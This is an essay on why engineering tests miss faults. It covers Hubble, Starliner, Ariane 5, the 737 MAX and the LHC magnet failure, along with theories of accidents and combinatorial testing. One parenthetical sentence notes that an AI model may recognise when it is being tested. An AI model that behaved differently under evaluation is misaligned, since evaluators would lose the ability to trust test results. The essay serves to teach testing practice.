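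The board found the corrector still in Perkin-Elmer's test chamber and worked out the most likely cause. Technicians had set the position of the lens by reflecting light from the polished end of a metal rod. A cap with a small hole covered the end to keep the light centred, and a dull coating was supposed to stop the cap from reflecting. Some of the coating had broken away beside the hole, so the technicians had probably measured from the cap instead of the rod. The lens then would not adjust far enough to match the measurement, so they added spacers to move it further. The need for spacers could have warned them that the measurement was wrong.

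The resulting error in the mirror was about ten times what the specification allowed. The board put the root-mean-square error in the reflected light at 0.4 wavelengths of the red laser light used in testing, or about 0.00025 millimetres. NASA had required 70% of a star's light to fall within a circle of 0.1 arcseconds in radius (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but in Hubble's images that much light was spread over a circle of 0.7 arcseconds in radius.

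Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments, and both showed the error. The inverse null corrector simulated the reflection from a perfect mirror, so it could test the main corrector without the real mirror. The refractive null corrector, made only of lenses, tested the real mirror separately.

| Instrument | What engineers tested with it | Accuracy, in wavelengths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (reflective) null corrector | The mirror | Intended to be 0.01, but the lens was misplaced | Mirror appeared nearly perfect |
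| Inverse null corrector | The main corrector | 0.14 | Clear error |
| Refractive null corrector | The mirror | 0.02 | Clear error |

Staff in the division that made the mirror discounted both warnings. They regarded only the main corrector as "certified", although the board could find no document certifying it. They assumed that a less precise instrument could not show that a more precise one was wrong. But an instrument accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength is too imprecise to confirm that a mirror is right to 0.01, yet it can still detect an error of 0.4. The refractive corrector was twenty times more accurate than it needed to be to detect an error that large.

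NASA also never tested the telescope's assembled optics at full accuracy. That would have required a large flat mirror, and perhaps an even larger spherical one to test the flat mirror, and would have cost about as much as the telescope assembly itself. Managers thought a less accurate test would be meaningless if both telescope mirrors had already passed their own tests. The board disagreed, because a much simpler test could have revealed an error as large as Hubble's. Engineers did test the assembled telescope through a small opening, but only to check where it focused.

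Astronauts later installed small mirrors that corrected the focus. Meanwhile, federal investigators found that NASA's test programmes were still fragmented and poorly supervised. The problems affected a $60 million camera that NASA was building to correct Hubble's vision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Test-Program Flaws Plague NASA, Probe Finds* (1991).

### Boeing Starliner, 2019 and 2024

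Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew to orbit, without a crew, on December 20, 2019. Its software set the mission clock from the Atlas V rocket but read the wrong value during the countdown, so the clock was about 11 hours off. After leaving the rocket, Starliner missed the engine burn that should have put it into a stable orbit. Its small thrusters also fired so often to keep it pointing precisely that the capsule no longer had enough propellant to reach the station. Flight controllers commanded a later burn and landed the capsule in New Mexico two days after launch.

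During the flight, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a second fault. Before re-entry, the crew capsule separates from the service module, which carries the main engines and much of the propellant. The software had the wrong instructions for the service module's thrusters after separation, which could have made them push the module back into the capsule and damage it. The engineers sent up a correction before landing, but they might not have searched for other faults if the clock had worked.

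John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, told reporters in February 2020 that the company had tested the mission in separate pieces because a single run from launch to docking would take more than 25 hours. The joint test with the rocket's maker ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. The missed burn was due minutes later, and Mulholland said the test would have revealed the problem if it had continued through the burn. Engineers had tested the separation before re-entry with a software imitation of the service module's propulsion controller instead of the controller itself.

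Splitting a long test into pieces can hide a fault that carries over from one piece to the next. Whoever starts the second piece has to supply its starting conditions, including the clock time. If they enter the correct time, they remove any clock error that would have carried over from the first piece. Both pieces can then pass even though the whole sequence would fail.

Boeing set aside $410 million, largely to pay for a second uncrewed flight. That is a lot to pay for skipping a test of a little over a day, although a full test also takes preparation, staff and scarce equipment. In 2020, a joint NASA and Boeing review made 80 recommendations, including an end-to-end test before each flight with as much of the real flight hardware as possible.

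On Starliner's first crewed flight, in June 2024, five of the service module's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working as the capsule approached the station. In later ground tests, engineers fired a thruster in the pattern used in flight and found that heat could make a Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and its two astronauts came home on a SpaceX spacecraft the following year. In its investigation, published in February 2026, NASA listed gaps in qualification among the causes, along with hardware failures and poor leadership.

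Several of the spacecraft's thrusters share an insulated housing, and its temperature depends on how often each one fires and how quickly the heat escapes. Engineers who qualify a single thruster on a test stand can miss that heat unless they reproduce both the housing and the firing pattern. An end-to-end software test would not have shown whether the thrusters could withstand the heat of the flight, so Boeing could correct the order of its software tests after 2019 and still have a thruster test that did not reproduce flight conditions.

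### Who decides that a test is representative

The sociologist John Downer thinks that no procedure can remove this problem entirely. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) gives the example of a soil bacterium that a German company had altered to turn crop waste into alcohol. Early safety tests used sterile soil, so they could not have revealed a danger that depended on other organisms. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to soil with its normal microorganisms, the wheat growing in it died within two weeks. How close this came to an environmental disaster is disputed, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that US regulators had formally approved field trials.

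As with Boeing's fuselage tests, the testers' theory of which conditions matter may contain the same mistake as the design. They could check their choice of conditions with another test, but that test would depend on assumptions of its own. Downer concludes that nobody can know for certain how representative a test is. (Testing an AI model adds a further difficulty if the model can recognise that it is in a test.)

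De Havilland's engineers would have accepted much of this. They recognised, in the court's words, that "Every test is to some extent a compromise", and they intended to check their results against calculation and experience. But both supported the belief that a structure that passed a double-pressure test was safe from fatigue. The court decided that the company had followed good engineering practice for the time. The Comet is therefore fairly strong evidence for Downer's argument, although de Havilland could have avoided this particular mistake by using a new test section in 1953.

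The Hubble case supports his argument less well. Perkin-Elmer's staff rejected an unwelcome result by doubting the instrument that produced it, which he argues people can always do. But two instruments of different designs both indicated the same kind of error, and it was unlikely that each had a separate fault that looked like a fault in the main corrector. Independent measurements cannot prove that a mirror is perfect, but when they disagree, at least one of the engineers' assumptions must be wrong. The engineers needed only to remeasure the corrector carefully to find out which one.

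Space engineers have a rule, "test as you fly", which means running the real hardware and software through the mission's actual sequence and conditions. Where they cannot, they are supposed to record the difference and justify it. Starliner's clock error and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket both support the rule. Ariane's engineers had simulated the output of the rocket's navigation unit instead of including the unit in their full system tests. But no team can follow the rule completely. The Comet's tank test omitted vibration, and Hubble's optics sagged under gravity when engineers tested the telescope on its side.

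The rule is also expensive to follow, so engineers have to choose where to apply it. The Hubble board's distinction between a precise test and a test for gross errors helps them choose. A full test of Hubble would have cost about as much as building the telescope assembly again, but comparing results from instruments Perkin-Elmer already owned would have cost very little. A cheap test is worth running if it can detect an error large enough to ruin the system and does not depend on the assumptions behind the main test.

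## Reused assumptions and interactions between working parts

A system can fail even though every part does what its specification requires. In the cooling-water example, suppose each pump has a switch that protects the motor by stopping it when it overheats. The switch works on the test bench. But the emergency in which the plant needs the water also heats the pump room, so both switches stop their motors and the plant loses its cooling. Whoever specified the switch assumed ordinary conditions, in which stopping a pump does no harm.

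Engineers are more likely to overlook an outdated assumption when they reuse a part. They are reluctant to change a part that has worked for years. But it worked under the old conditions, and its design may depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down because they had always been true.

### Why engineers cannot test every interaction

A system with 50 subsystems has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of subsystems and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 groups of three. If engineers spent a day on each, the pairs would take more than three years and the groups of three almost 54 years. Even if each subsystem can only be on or off, the system has 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about a million billion.

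Engineers can do much better by testing many pairs at once. Every test of the whole system puts each of the 1,225 pairs into one of four states: both on, both off, or one on and the other off, either way round. Nine tests are enough to put every pair into all four:

1. In the first test, switch everything off.
2. In the other eight tests, switch each subsystem on five times, using a different set of five tests for each subsystem. There are 56 ways to choose five tests from eight, which is enough for 50 subsystems.

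Any two subsystems are both off in the first test. Each is on in five of the other eight tests, so both are on in at least two of them. No two subsystems are on in the same five tests, so each is also on in some test where the other is off.

Software engineers call this combinatorial testing. Whether it finds most faults depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. One medical ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, so a test of all pairs could have found the fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software:

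| Software | What the earlier studies found |
|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of 109 faults, and the most complex needed four conditions |
| A web browser and a web server | One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six |
| Planning software on a NASA spacecraft | Testing all pairs detected over 80% of some kinds of fault, but only about half of those in the planning engine and interface |

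No failure in the software that Kuhn and his colleagues reviewed took more than six conditions to trigger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, says in *Our Research Program* that the same limit has since held for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

If the limit also holds for a new program, testers can come close to exhaustive testing with a manageable number of tests. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. Covering every combination of any four inputs takes at least 10⁴ = 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. That is too many to write by hand, but a computer can generate them. For combinations of two inputs, one tool covered every pair of values in 180 tests.

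However, the data come from failures that somebody noticed and explained. Of 342 medical recalls, 233 contained too little information to count the conditions. A failure that needs ten conditions would happen rarely and be hard to diagnose, so it would be less likely to appear in such data. Combinatorial tests may also miss faults that depend on the order of events. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) found that faults that are hard to reproduce seem to need more interacting factors. Some of these factors are indirect, such as timing, and the tests find the fault only if those factors happen to be present.

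Testers also have to choose which values to combine. They usually divide a quantity such as speed into a few ranges and test one value from each. If the dangerous value lies outside all the ranges, no combination will include it. Kuhn and colleagues classify the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as a failure triggered by a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than on earlier rockets. Testers could have found the problem without combining values, but only by testing at the new rocket's velocity.

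### Ariane 5 Flight 501, 1996

Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a navigation unit that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The unit measured the rocket's movements and sent the measurements to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one running as a backup.

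Before launch, each unit had to align itself by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation. The alignment calculation makes sense only while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which happened nine seconds before the planned launch. If the countdown then stopped, they could resume it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

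The board reconstructed the failure from flight data and from the memory of both units, which searchers recovered from a mangrove swamp:

1. The alignment code kept running after lift-off. One of its results, the horizontal bias, depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4.
2. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the code tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
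3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, and the backup unit did so.
4. The active unit ran the same software on the same movements, and it shut down less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data about its own error. The main computer treated these as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.
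6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, because a broken unit should stop and let the working one take over. But two copies of the same program make the same error given the same input, so a software fault could disable both units, just as the shared power supply could stop both pumps in the cooling-water example. Both units were in working order when they shut down, and the supplier had built them to specification.

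The programmers had known that a conversion could fail. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer within its 80% workload limit, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or far below the danger level. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked whether it was still true on Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

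Partners at several contractual levels had approved the decision about which variables to protect. Outside experts also took part in the rocket's reviews, which resolved thousands of other problems. But the code did not mention the reasons for leaving three variables unprotected, and those reasons were hard to find in the project's documents. The reviewers never fully analysed the limits of the alignment code or noticed that the planned tests could not expose them. The board recommended that future reviewers examine "the substance of arguments" instead of checking only that somebody had done the verification.

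Either of two tests could have revealed the fault. The supplier could have put a unit on a turntable and given it simulated accelerations from an Ariane 5 flight. It did not, because the specification did not include the trajectory. Engineers also simulated complete flights many times, and had originally planned to include the real navigation units. In 1992 they decided to use a software imitation of the units instead, for four reasons:

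- They expected the units to be fully qualified by then through their own tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the rocket's navigation.
- They could make a software model fail in chosen ways, but not a real unit.
- A real unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which made them hard to connect.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but thought a less precise test with the real units would have been better than none. When engineers later ran the unit's software with the flight's actual trajectory, it failed in the same way.

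The engineers who simulated whole flights relied on the unit's own tests, which were based on a specification that did not describe any particular flight. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because the horizontal bias on that rocket could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the programme decided to switch off the alignment code after lift-off, stop the units from shutting down after an error, and test them with real trajectories.

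### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner first certified in 1967. Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient competitor, and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. The old wings were too close to the ground for the larger engines to fit in the usual position, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

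Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes as a way to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

US rules let the maker of a modified aircraft reassess only the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure. The procedure worked well for separate changes, but did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft, including those with its crew.

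MCAS also changed during development. The most detailed account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It is harsh about both Boeing and the FAA, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records. At first, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. Then test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers agreed to let MCAS work at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate repeatedly.

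The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can damage them. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair or adjustment. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS with more safeguards on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

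On the MAX, Boeing relied on the pilots to correct an unwanted activation. Its documents recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but also that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, with a result the pilot called "catastrophic". In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. It never gave the FAA the ten-second result, and no rule specifically required it to.

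Safety depended heavily on the pilots. As a rough calculation, suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in a million flight hours, and one crew in 100 reacts too slowly. The combination would cause a catastrophe once in 100 million hours, ten times the usual regulatory limit of one in a billion. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the sensor fault does not itself slow the crew down. On the first MAX that crashed, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and produced false airspeed and altitude readings. These effects made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong, and engineers cannot measure that difficulty by triggering only MCAS in a simulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended re-examining the assumed reaction times when several alarms sound at once.

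Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. On the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS was being made more powerful.

Boeing did not update its certification plans, or some of the accompanying safety documents, to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, where employees with FAA authorisation approved the work. The FAA at first kept control of two important safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

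Delegation cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA still controlled both analyses for at least eight months after Boeing expanded MCAS. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the expansion many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that separate groups had each received fragments of the information, which made it difficult for anyone to recognise what the change meant. Boeing also had a motive to make MCAS look minor. Notes from a 2013 meeting record a concern that if employees emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact".

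Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, after a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in a similar way on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated nose-down commands as the second. The redesigned MCAS uses both sensors.

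### Normal accidents and failures of control

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents because their design combines interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last with too little slack for people to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture rarely causes trouble elsewhere, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

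A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought that in such a system a few small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody expected, and spread before anyone can stop them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He doubted that better management could prevent them, because operators need freedom to deal with surprises in a complex system, but tight coupling calls for strict central control, and an organisation cannot easily have both. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each one adds interactions.

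Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. He placed industries on a chart by his own judgement, and it is easy to call a system complex when you already know it has had a strange accident. A fair test would have people rate systems without knowing their accident records, then compare the two. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised the lack of measures in 1999, and added that the theory applies to only a small share of accidents. He later argued that even Three Mile Island, which had inspired the theory, had ordinary causes. A valve had stuck open at a similar plant 18 months earlier, and the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Perrow agreed that most accidents come from ordinary failures, and he did not count the Challenger disaster as a normal accident.

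Ariane 5 was tightly coupled, because it broke up just over two seconds after the units shut down. The fault also spread from a calculation meant for the launch pad to the engine nozzles, which fits Perrow's idea of an unplanned interaction. But the accident was not inevitable. It began with one value outside its expected range, which a feasible test would have exposed, and engineers could have removed the interaction by switching off code that the rocket did not need.

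The 737 MAX fits Perrow's account less well. The pilots had minutes to respond, and another crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault the day before the Lion Air crash. The interaction between the sensor, MCAS and the cockpit alarms was hard to understand in flight, as Perrow would expect, but it was less obscure on the ground, where a Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS.

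In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson objects to equating safety with reliability, the probability that a part does what its specification requires. A reliable part can still cause an accident if the specification is wrong. Ariane's navigation units shut down as specified, but a unit that had kept sending its best estimate might have saved the rocket.

For Leveson, accidents are failures of control. A controller, which can be a computer, a person or an organisation, has to keep a process within safe limits. To do so it needs an accurate picture of the process, and many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. Her approach finds a mistaken picture at several levels in the two cases:

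| Controller | What it controlled | What was wrong with its picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5's main computer | The engine nozzles | It treated diagnostic data as the rocket's movements |
| MCAS | The stabilizer | It used a false angle of attack |
| The pilots | The aircraft | Boeing had not told them about MCAS before the first crash |
| The FAA | Approval of the design | Some of its documents described a weaker version of MCAS |

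Leveson's account explains the Ariane failure better than Perrow's, and it suggests remedies where he saw little hope. She and several colleagues argued in 2009 that Perrow had underestimated what engineers can do besides adding backups. The Ariane board had made part of the same criticism in 1996, when it complained that the programme was designed mainly to cope with random failures.

The 737 MAX is weaker evidence against reliability methods. A sensor failed, and adding a second one is a traditional remedy. Engineers doing an ordinary failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) would have asked what happens if the sensor reads too high. In 2016, Boeing's engineers considered a faulty sensor together with repeated activation, and decided that pilots could handle it with familiar techniques. They had found the right failure with their method, but underrated its severity because they relied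 on an optimistic assumption about pilots.

Leveson's theory shares a weakness with Perrow's. After almost any accident, an investigator can name a limit that somebody should have enforced, so a good explanation of Ariane 5 in hindsight only modestly supports the theory. A stronger test is whether engineers using her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), find such problems before an accident.

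## The Large Hadron Collider failure during commissioning in 2008

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator near Geneva that collides two beams of protons in a 26.7-kilometre ring. CERN, the European laboratory that built it, sent the first beams around the ring on September 10, 2008. Nine days later, a soldered joint between two magnets failed while engineers were commissioning the last of the ring's eight sectors. An electrical arc burned into the cooling system, and escaping helium pushed nearby magnets out of place. CERN had to remove 53 magnets from the tunnel. Rossi (2009), in *Superconductivity*, put the delay at more than a year and blamed faults of "design, execution and diagnostics".

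The joint was defective, but the automatic protection, like Ariane 5's navigation units, worked as specified. CERN (2008) reported that the systems for detecting the fault, cutting the power and draining the stored energy all behaved as expected. They could not prevent the damage because their designers had planned for a different kind of fault.

### Superconducting magnets and their joints

A magnetic field bends the protons' path around the ring, and protons with more energy need a stronger field. The LHC's main magnets are 1,232 dipoles, each 15 metres long and weighing 30 tonnes. Liquid helium keeps their superconducting coils at 1.9 kelvin (about −271°C), where they have no electrical resistance and can carry thousands of amperes without heating up. At the design current of about 11,850 amperes, the magnets can steer protons with an energy of 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV). Halving the current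 halves this energy, so engineers describe a test current by the corresponding beam energy, even when there is no beam.

A quench begins when a small piece of superconductor gets slightly too warm. Its resistance returns, the current heats it further, and the warm region spreads. Quenches are routine in new magnets, and one sector had 27 before reaching 11,173 amperes. They are dangerous only if the energy stored in the magnets cannot be discharged safely. Each dipole stores about 7 megajoules at full current, and each sector has 154 dipoles in series.

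Between magnets, the superconducting cable runs inside a thick copper bar called the busbar. While the cable is superconducting, the copper carries almost no current. If the cable quenches, the copper carries the current while the power supply shuts down and resistors drain the energy.

At each junction between magnets, technicians had to solder the cable ends together and connect the copper on either side. Solder has some resistance even at 1.9 kelvin, but the specification required each joint to stay below 0.6 nano-ohms (billionths of an ohm). The LHC has about 10,000 joints between magnets. Myers (2009), in *CERN MAC Introduction*, counted 23,912 joints in the main circuits, including those inside the magnets.

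### From a bad joint to displaced magnets

A CERN task force led by Philippe Lebrun concluded that the failed joint had a resistance of about 220 nano-ohms, more than 350 times the limit. It lacked solder, and there was a break in the copper beside it. The arc had destroyed the joint, so CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) conceded that the precise origin of the fault would "always remain speculative". But technicians produced similar defects in the laboratory by departing a long way from the soldering procedure. A computer simulation of a 220 nano-ohm joint with poor copper contact also matched the measurements from the incident, according to Saban and Pojer, in *What did we learn without beam in 2008?*

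On September 19, operators were raising the current by 10 amperes a second towards the level needed for 5.5 TeV. At about 8,700 amperes the joint went into thermal runaway, in which heat increased its resistance and the higher resistance produced more heat. In less than a second the voltage across it reached 1 volt. The power supply switched off, and resistors were switched into the circuit to drain the stored energy. But a large magnet keeps driving current until that energy is gone, so when the joint melted, the current crossed the gap as an arc.

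Saban and Pojer put the energy that went into arcs at 275 megajoules, almost half of the total stored. Rossi's figure of 7 megajoules per dipole gives about the same proportion. Stored energy grows with the square of the current, so at 8,710 amperes the sector held about

154 × 7 × (8,710 / 11,850)² ≈ 580 megajoules.

The arc punctured the vessel that held the liquid helium. This vessel sits inside a second enclosure, and the vacuum between them keeps heat out, as in a thermos flask. Helium rushed into the vacuum and expanded as it warmed. Spring-loaded relief discs opened and let some of it into the tunnel, but the pressure still rose above the design limit of about 1.5 times atmospheric pressure.

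Barriers divide the vacuum enclosure into compartments about 214 metres long. Even at the design limit, the helium would have pushed on a barrier with about 15 tonnes per square metre, because there was still a vacuum on the other side. The actual force broke the magnets at the barriers away from their anchors in the concrete floor. The moving magnets damaged their connections to neighbouring magnets, and more arcs formed. Soot and scraps of insulation spread along the beam pipes. Physics World's *LHC report confirms electrical fault* (2008) puts the helium loss at about two tonnes at first and another four later.

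### Why the protection system reacted too late

The LHC's quench detectors monitored the magnets closely, but the busbars and joints had only a 1-volt threshold for the whole dipole circuit of a sector. Just before the runaway, the voltage across the bad joint was

8,700 amperes × 220 nano-ohms = 0.0019 volts,

or about one five-hundredth of the threshold.

A low threshold for a whole circuit would have been hard to use because magnets produce a voltage whenever their current changes. A dipole that stores 7 megajoules at full current produces about 1 volt when the current rises by 10 amperes a second, so 154 of them together produce about 150 volts. A detector that covers the whole circuit has to distinguish a fault's voltage from that much larger signal.

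The designers had also modelled what happens when a busbar quenches, and tests had supported their model. In a sound busbar, the copper takes the current and the heat spreads along it. The power supply switches off at 1 volt, which at 8,700 amperes corresponds to a resistance of 115 micro-ohms (millionths of an ohm). The busbar has a cross-section of 280 square millimetres, so a little under two metres of it would have that resistance at room temperature. The power supply would therefore switch off while the copper was still far too cool to melt.

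At the failed joint, the current could not pass through the busbar's copper and had to cross a short length of cable, which contains much less copper. If the cable has a twentieth as much, the current is 20 times as concentrated. Heating grows with the square of that concentration, so each cubic centimetre of copper heats up 400 times as fast. The resistance also has to build up over a few centimetres instead of two metres, so the metal may be close to melting by the time the resistance reaches 115 micro-ohms.

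The model left out this kind of localised fault, and tests on busbars with continuous copper could not have exposed the omission. Those tests confirmed that 1 volt was low enough for the fault the designers had considered, much as Boeing's tests with engine blades confirmed that its fuselage could survive a single large tear.

### The temperature rise on September 15

The joint had begun to warm the helium around it at least four days before it failed. On September 15, operators held the sector at 7,000 amperes, and the temperature near the joint rose by about 40 millikelvin (thousandths of a degree). Saban and Pojer describe a rise of 30 millikelvin per hour during a plateau that lasted an hour. The task force estimated that this took 10.7 watts of heat. The heat from a resistance is the current squared times the resistance:

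7,000² × 0.00000022 = 10.8 watts.

The agreement checks the arithmetic, but it is not separate evidence for a resistance of 220 nano-ohms, since the heat and the current determine the resistance. The computer simulation is better evidence because it also had to reproduce how the joint failed.

The same formula gives the heat at other currents:

| Situation | Current (amperes) | Heat in the joint (watts) | Voltage across the joint (millivolts) |
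|---|---|---|---|
| Bad joint, first beams on September 10 | about 730 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Bad joint, September 15 | 7,000 | 10.8 | 1.5 |
| Bad joint, just before it failed on September 19 | 8,700 | 16.7 | 1.9 |
| Joint at the specified limit, full design current | 11,850 | 0.08 | 0.007 |

The first beams circulated at low energy, so the magnets needed only about 730 amperes and the bad joint gave off about a tenth of a watt. The successful start-up on September 10 therefore provided almost no evidence that the joints could carry high currents.

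On September 15 the joint was producing more than 100 times the heat of a sound joint at full current, but nobody recognised the signal. CERN did not yet have a method for finding bad joints from helium temperatures. The readings were also hard to interpret because automatic controls were adjusting the cooling, which can hide a small source of heat. After the incident, engineers worked out how to repeat the measurement under controlled cooling, and checked the method by putting an electric heater inside a magnet to imitate a bad joint.

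The new method revealed two more suspect regions, in other sectors. Voltage measurements showed that the joints between the magnets there were good, but that two joints inside magnets were bad, one with a resistance of about 100 nano-ohms. Both magnets had reached full performance in their individual tests and passed the tests of their complete sectors. Engineers then went back to the data from the individual tests and confirmed the bad joints.

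High resistance alone was evidently not enough to destroy a joint. These two probably survived because their copper was sound enough to prevent thermal runaway. A test that checked only whether a magnet reached full current would have passed both, although engineers already had measurements that could have exposed the defects.

### The maximum credible incident

The designers had sized the relief devices for a maximum credible incident in which 2 kilograms of helium a second escaped into the vacuum enclosure. Each compartment had two, each about 90 millimetres across. On September 19 the flow reached about 20 kilograms a second, or 23 according to Saban and Pojer. The devices opened as intended but were far too small for that flow.

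CERN then redefined the worst case as a helium flow of 40 kilograms a second, twice the flow in the incident. Myers called this the "Maximum Conceivable Incident" and described it as the rupture of all the enclosures connected to the magnets. Nobody had calculated its probability, although most specialists thought it was close to zero. This was a more cautious way to set the limit, because engineers now had to predict only how fast the helium could escape if everything around it broke, not which fault would release it.

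To handle the larger flow without exceeding the permitted pressure, CERN decided to increase the total area of the relief openings 40-fold. Most of the increase would come from a new port, 200 millimetres across, on every dipole. The 12 new ports in each compartment have about 30 times the combined area of the two original relief devices. New devices on existing openings would supply most of the rest. The ports protect against any fault that releases helium at up to the new limit, including faults nobody has listed. But they do not prevent joints from failing, and CERN could cut them only into sectors it had warmed up.

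### The quality record

Technicians can measure a resistance of a few nano-ohms only when the cable is superconducting, after they have closed and cooled the whole sector. During assembly, CERN therefore had to rely on indirect evidence that the joints were good. Technicians made witness samples, which are extra joints that inspectors can test in place of the real ones, and the task force found these in order. The soldering equipment also recorded data automatically, but the data that might have shown how the failed joint was made had been lost.

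Good witness samples show that technicians can make a sound joint by following the procedure, but they are weak evidence that technicians followed it everywhere in the tunnel. Even 70 good samples could not rule out a few bad joints among 10,000. The missing soldering data was more relevant because it would have come from the joint itself. A reviewer could have treated its absence as a reason to inspect the joint again, but would have needed a rule that missing data counts as a failed check.

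### The repairs and a second defect

CERN removed 39 dipoles and 14 assemblies containing quadrupoles, the magnets that focus the beam. It had enough spares to begin replacing the damaged magnets within three months, and it lowered the last replacement into the tunnel on April 30, 2009. Engineers also strengthened the anchors of the magnets at the vacuum barriers.

The new protection system measured the voltage across each length of busbar separately, with a threshold of 0.3 millivolts, whereas the old one had a threshold of 1 volt for the whole circuit. A 220 nano-ohm joint produces 0.3 millivolts at about 1,400 amperes, so the new system could have detected the bad joint at less than a sixth of the current at which it failed. CERN had to lay about 160 kilometres of signal cable to install the new system.

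In early 2009 CERN planned to restart at 5 TeV per beam. But closer inspection during the repairs showed that the soldering process itself could leave gaps in the copper, or voids between the copper and the cable, so the problem extended well beyond one badly made joint. A joint with this defect might still connect the two cables perfectly. While the joint was superconducting, current would pass through the cable without heating it, and the new detectors would show nothing unusual. If the joint then quenched, the current would have to cross the gap through the cable alone, as it had on September 19.

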